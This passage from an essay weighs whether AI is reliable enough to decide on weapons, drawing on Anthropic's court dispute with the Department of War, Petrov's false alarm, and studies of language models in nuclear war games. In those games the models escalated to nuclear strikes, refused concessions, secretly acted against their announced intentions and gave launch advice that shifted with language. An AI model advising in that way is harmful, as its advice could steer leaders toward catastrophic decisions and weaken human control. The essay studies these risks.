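| Illinois's therapy law | Forbids AI therapists and requires a person to approve treatment plans | Partly; it also protects jobs |
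| California's insurance law | Requires a clinician to make denials | Partly; it also makes a person answerable |
| Utah's trials | Permit AI while the state collects evidence | Yes |
| US prescribing bill | Would permit AI after state and federal authorization | Yes, through the federal regulator |
| EU AI Act | Requires evidence and human oversight for high-risk uses, and forbids a few others | Mostly for high-risk uses; the bans mainly protect people's rights |

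None of these rules requires absolute reliability. Even the strictest engineering standards set the maximum failure rate above zero, and the laws mostly leave the limit to a regulator, a developer or a clinician.

One way to tell what a rule rests on is to ask what would change if somebody proved that a program makes fewer and milder errors than the people who now do the job. Under the drafts for IEC 61508 and EASA's proposal, that proof would be a large part of an application for approval. In Illinois it would make no difference until legislators changed the law, and California's insurers would still need a clinician for every denial. California's requirement has a good reason behind it, since a patient who is denied a treatment can ask a clinician to explain and reconsider. Illinois's ban is harder to defend as a permanent rule, because legislators could have exempted any program that randomized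 trials had shown to be as safe and effective as a therapist.

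## Should AI decide when to use weapons?

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI built only for military use. Apart from the general laws of war, most limits on AI in weapons come from military policy, company contracts and government statements.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was using Anthropic's Claude models for work such as analyzing intelligence and planning operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Department demanded that the company drop both exceptions and allow any lawful use.

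Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defense, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. Like Topol's advice on health chatbots, this is an argument for waiting. His objection to mass surveillance is different, because he would presumably object more if AI did it perfectly.

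Amodei didn't say what error rate would change his mind. It would have to be very low, because most people in a war zone are not fighters. Suppose a drone watches a town of 10,000 people, 50 of whom are enemy fighters. If it recognizes 90 percent of the fighters and mistakes 1 percent of the civilians for fighters, it will pick out 45 fighters and about 100 civilians. For civilians to make up less than a twentieth of its targets, it must mistake fewer than one in about 4,200 civilians for a fighter. Testers could measure this on recorded footage, but the enemy can change how its fighters look and move. Parnas made a similar point about missile decoys.

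A company that calls its own product inadequate is somewhat credible, because it risks losing sales. But Anthropic also benefited from its refusal. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines after refusal to let its technology be used* (2026) reports a sharp rise in downloads of Claude. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former Navy combat pilot, welcomes Anthropic's stance but accuses the AI industry of overselling its products. She thinks that language models make too many errors for warfare and that people should oversee every military use of AI. Her position is stricter than Amodei's, which leaves room for weapons that nobody oversees.

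The Department also had a serious argument, which was that governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters and courts for how they fight. An army also needs to know that its tools will work. By the definition used so far, a model that declines a task during a battle has failed just as surely as one that picks the wrong target. Some military uses leave no time or means to ask a person. Ships have long carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot. But these are arguments for particular weapons and don't show that a language model is reliable enough to control one.

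### The dispute in court

On February 27, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk" on March 3, and his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI agreed to replace Anthropic on classified systems, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the decision had been rushed.

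Anthropic sued in two courts under two laws and got opposite results. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a California judge ruled for the company on August 27. The law in that case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that enforcing a contract's terms in good faith was neither. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Department under a law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

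Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

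The judges were deciding what the Department may refuse to buy, so neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. But the outcome could affect what people learn about reliability. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If a company could lose all its military business by saying its product isn't ready, it has a strong reason not to say so.

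The Department is expanding its use of autonomy. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. A senator introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

### Moral objections to autonomous weapons

Many people would object to autonomous weapons even if they never hit the wrong person. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Catholic theologians supported Anthropic in court, arguing that its position conforms with Catholic teaching, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

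Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued in 2013 that a person should deliberate before taking a life and bear the weight of having done so. A machine can do neither, so using one to kill reduces people to mere targets. But a gunner who shells a map reference never thinks about individual victims either, and few people consider artillery immoral for that reason. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers, because they don't kill out of fear or revenge. Nobody has tested this in a war, but if it proved true, civilians would have good reason to prefer the machines.

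A better objection is that soldiers can refuse orders, as they sometimes do when a ruler tells them to fire on protesters. An army of obedient machines would remove that obstacle, and more reliable machines would make the problem worse. Engineers could build machines that refuse some orders, but somebody would have to choose which ones, and that choice was largely what Anthropic and the Department were fighting about.

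Another objection is the responsibility gap, which led Sparrow to call for a ban on these weapons. Governments have so far agreed only to keep talking. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for more work on a possible agreement, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against, and China abstained.

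### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

A drone's mistake might kill a family, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions within an hour, and nobody could call the missiles back. The best-known argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons is based on the story of Stanislav Petrov.

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the alert as highly reliable. Petrov's job was to report such alerts to his superiors, who might then have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing.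 Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

Petrov used knowledge that the warning system didn't have, such as what a real attack would probably look like. His case resembles Meehl's example of the man with a broken leg.

But Petrov's decision is weak evidence that people are safer than machines. He later said that he had been far from certain, so another officer might have passed the alarm on. Their superiors might then have dismissed it. A simple rule, such as "report no attack until radar confirms it", would have led to the same decision. People also made a terrible decision that month. On September 1, Soviet commanders ordered a fighter pilot to shoot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, and all 269 people on board died.

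More stories like Petrov's would not help much, because even ten correct rejections in a row would not rule out a chance of about one in four that officers accept the next false alarm. The sample is also biased, as Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence*, because we can look back only on crises that ended without nuclear war.

### Why no track record can exist

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, in August 1945, and no country has had to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack, so an AI that made this decision would have no record of real use. If people would tolerate one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, and a serious alarm occurs once every ten years, the AI could launch by mistake on at most one alarm in 1,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require about 3,000 alarms without a mistaken launch, which would take about 30,000 years.

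Simulated alarms are quicker, but their designers may forget something, as the designers of the Thule radar forgot the moon. The shortage of real cases also makes the AI harder to build. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that developers have little data for training or testing such systems, so one that does well in simulations may struggle in a real crisis. Testers also have no set of correct answers on whether to retaliate, so even with a perfect simulation they couldn't know which decisions to count as mistakes.

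Presidents have no track record of responding to nuclear attacks either, so nobody can show that they are reliable. The better reason to leave the decision to them is that automating it would gain little. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait until it is certain it has been attacked and retaliate hours later, so it doesn't need a machine's speed. The nuclear case fits Gardiner's conditions for maximin much better than the village prescribing program did, because leaving the decision to a person gives up little.

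That reasoning is weaker for a country that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a first strike. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could still retaliate if its leaders were dead. The system reportedly passes authority to officers in a protected bunker instead of launching by itself. Its defenders say that it makes war less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to act on a doubtful warning. AI could strengthen the case for such systems if it made submarines easier to find, a possibility that former US officials discuss in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

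### War games with language models

Researchers have no real cases to study, so they have used games instead. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 crises. In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of war, the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

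At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it used them or escalated further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
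| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

The last column represents three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once, and the game's random accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice, after it had already made extreme choices. No model ever made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with a deadline, so a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it fairly safe.

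Some of this comes from the game's rules. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so escalating was often good play. People also launch nuclear weapons in computer games, and Payne had no human players for comparison. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defense institute RUSI, Leo Keay thinks the games offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. In his own simulations, which use more realistic scenarios, nuclear strikes usually stayed limited. The models in Payne's study are also old now.

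In a larger study, models chose nuclear options much less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in thousands of variations. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and no model used them in more than 1.9 percent. But when the researchers asked the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of questions. Some of this variation came from the models' usual randomness, which the researchers had left on, but a leader who asked for advice only once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice.

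The language a model works in can change its advice on whether to use weapons. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked models to advise a country on whether to destroy a rival that could not strike back. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a further test, the prompt stayed in English and only the language of the model's reasoning changed. The launch rate fell from 93 percent with reasoning in English to 37 percent with reasoning in Japanese. The scenario makes launching a certain win and never mentions civilians, so these rates can't predict what a model would advise in a real crisis. They are better evidence that a detail testers could easily overlook can change the advice.

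### What governments have promised

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons and carry warnings and orders. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that AI in those systems will not initiate a decision to use the weapons on its own. Its stated reasons are largely about reliability. AI can malfunction, be hacked and produce false or misleading outputs, any of which could lead to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use. The resolution adds that AI could leave leaders less time and distort the information they rely on.

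The resolution isn't binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits AI could bring to these systems, and China's reasons were similar. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored other nuclear risks from AI and the differences in how states manage their weapons.

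According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but he considered it a success to get the same sentence into both countries' accounts of a meeting.

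The next step was broader but vaguer. Trump and Xi met on November 19, 2026, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A strike by a single drone might fall under the first phrase but not the second. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. Bessent's account is useful evidence of what both leaders are willing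 to have attributed to them, but it contains nothing that either country could verify.

On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI in command and early-warning systems. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

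### The case for AI in early warning

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, told ChinaTalk that AI belongs throughout the nuclear command system, except in the decision to launch. He expects it to be "hugely beneficial" for detecting attacks. A program could compare satellite images with radar within seconds, and it could learn to recognize sunlight on clouds. Engineers can also check whether a program detects real launches, because countries regularly test missiles and send rockets into space. They learn within the hour whether an alarm was false.

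But better warning systems would not make an alarm trustworthy, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an attack comes every 1,000 years on average and the system always detects it. If the system also gives a false alarm every ten years, only about one alarm in 100 is real. If AI cuts false alarms to one per century, about one in 11 is real. Fewer false alarms mean fewer chances for disaster, but an officer should still assume that an alarm is probably false. Most officers would retire without ever seeing an alarm, so they might find it much harder than Petrov did to doubt one.

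### Advice that shapes the decision

Militaries already use AI models to advise strategists, Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though he said, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." A leader with ten minutes to decide can't examine the satellite data and depends on what others have selected. If a program estimates a 95 percent chance that an attack is real and ranks three responses, all of them strikes, the leader still formally makes the decision, but the program has already left out the option of waiting. Automation bias makes this worse. RSIS warns that officers under pressure may rely too much on a machine's advice because it seems more objective than a person's.

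Governments have promised different degrees of human control over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them, and Britain and France have made a similar commitment. The 2024 US-Chinese statement covers only the decision itself. A country could comply with it even if AI detected the attack, judged the enemy's intentions and drew up the list of responses, as long as a person chose from the list.

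The longer American wording is better, but it doesn't say how much a person must do, and RSIS lists the definition of human control as an open question. Armed forces could test their officers with planted errors, as an agency can test its reviewers. They could stage a false alarm that the AI confidently reports as a real attack, then count how many officers agree. If most do, human control over the launch adds little protection against the AI's errors.
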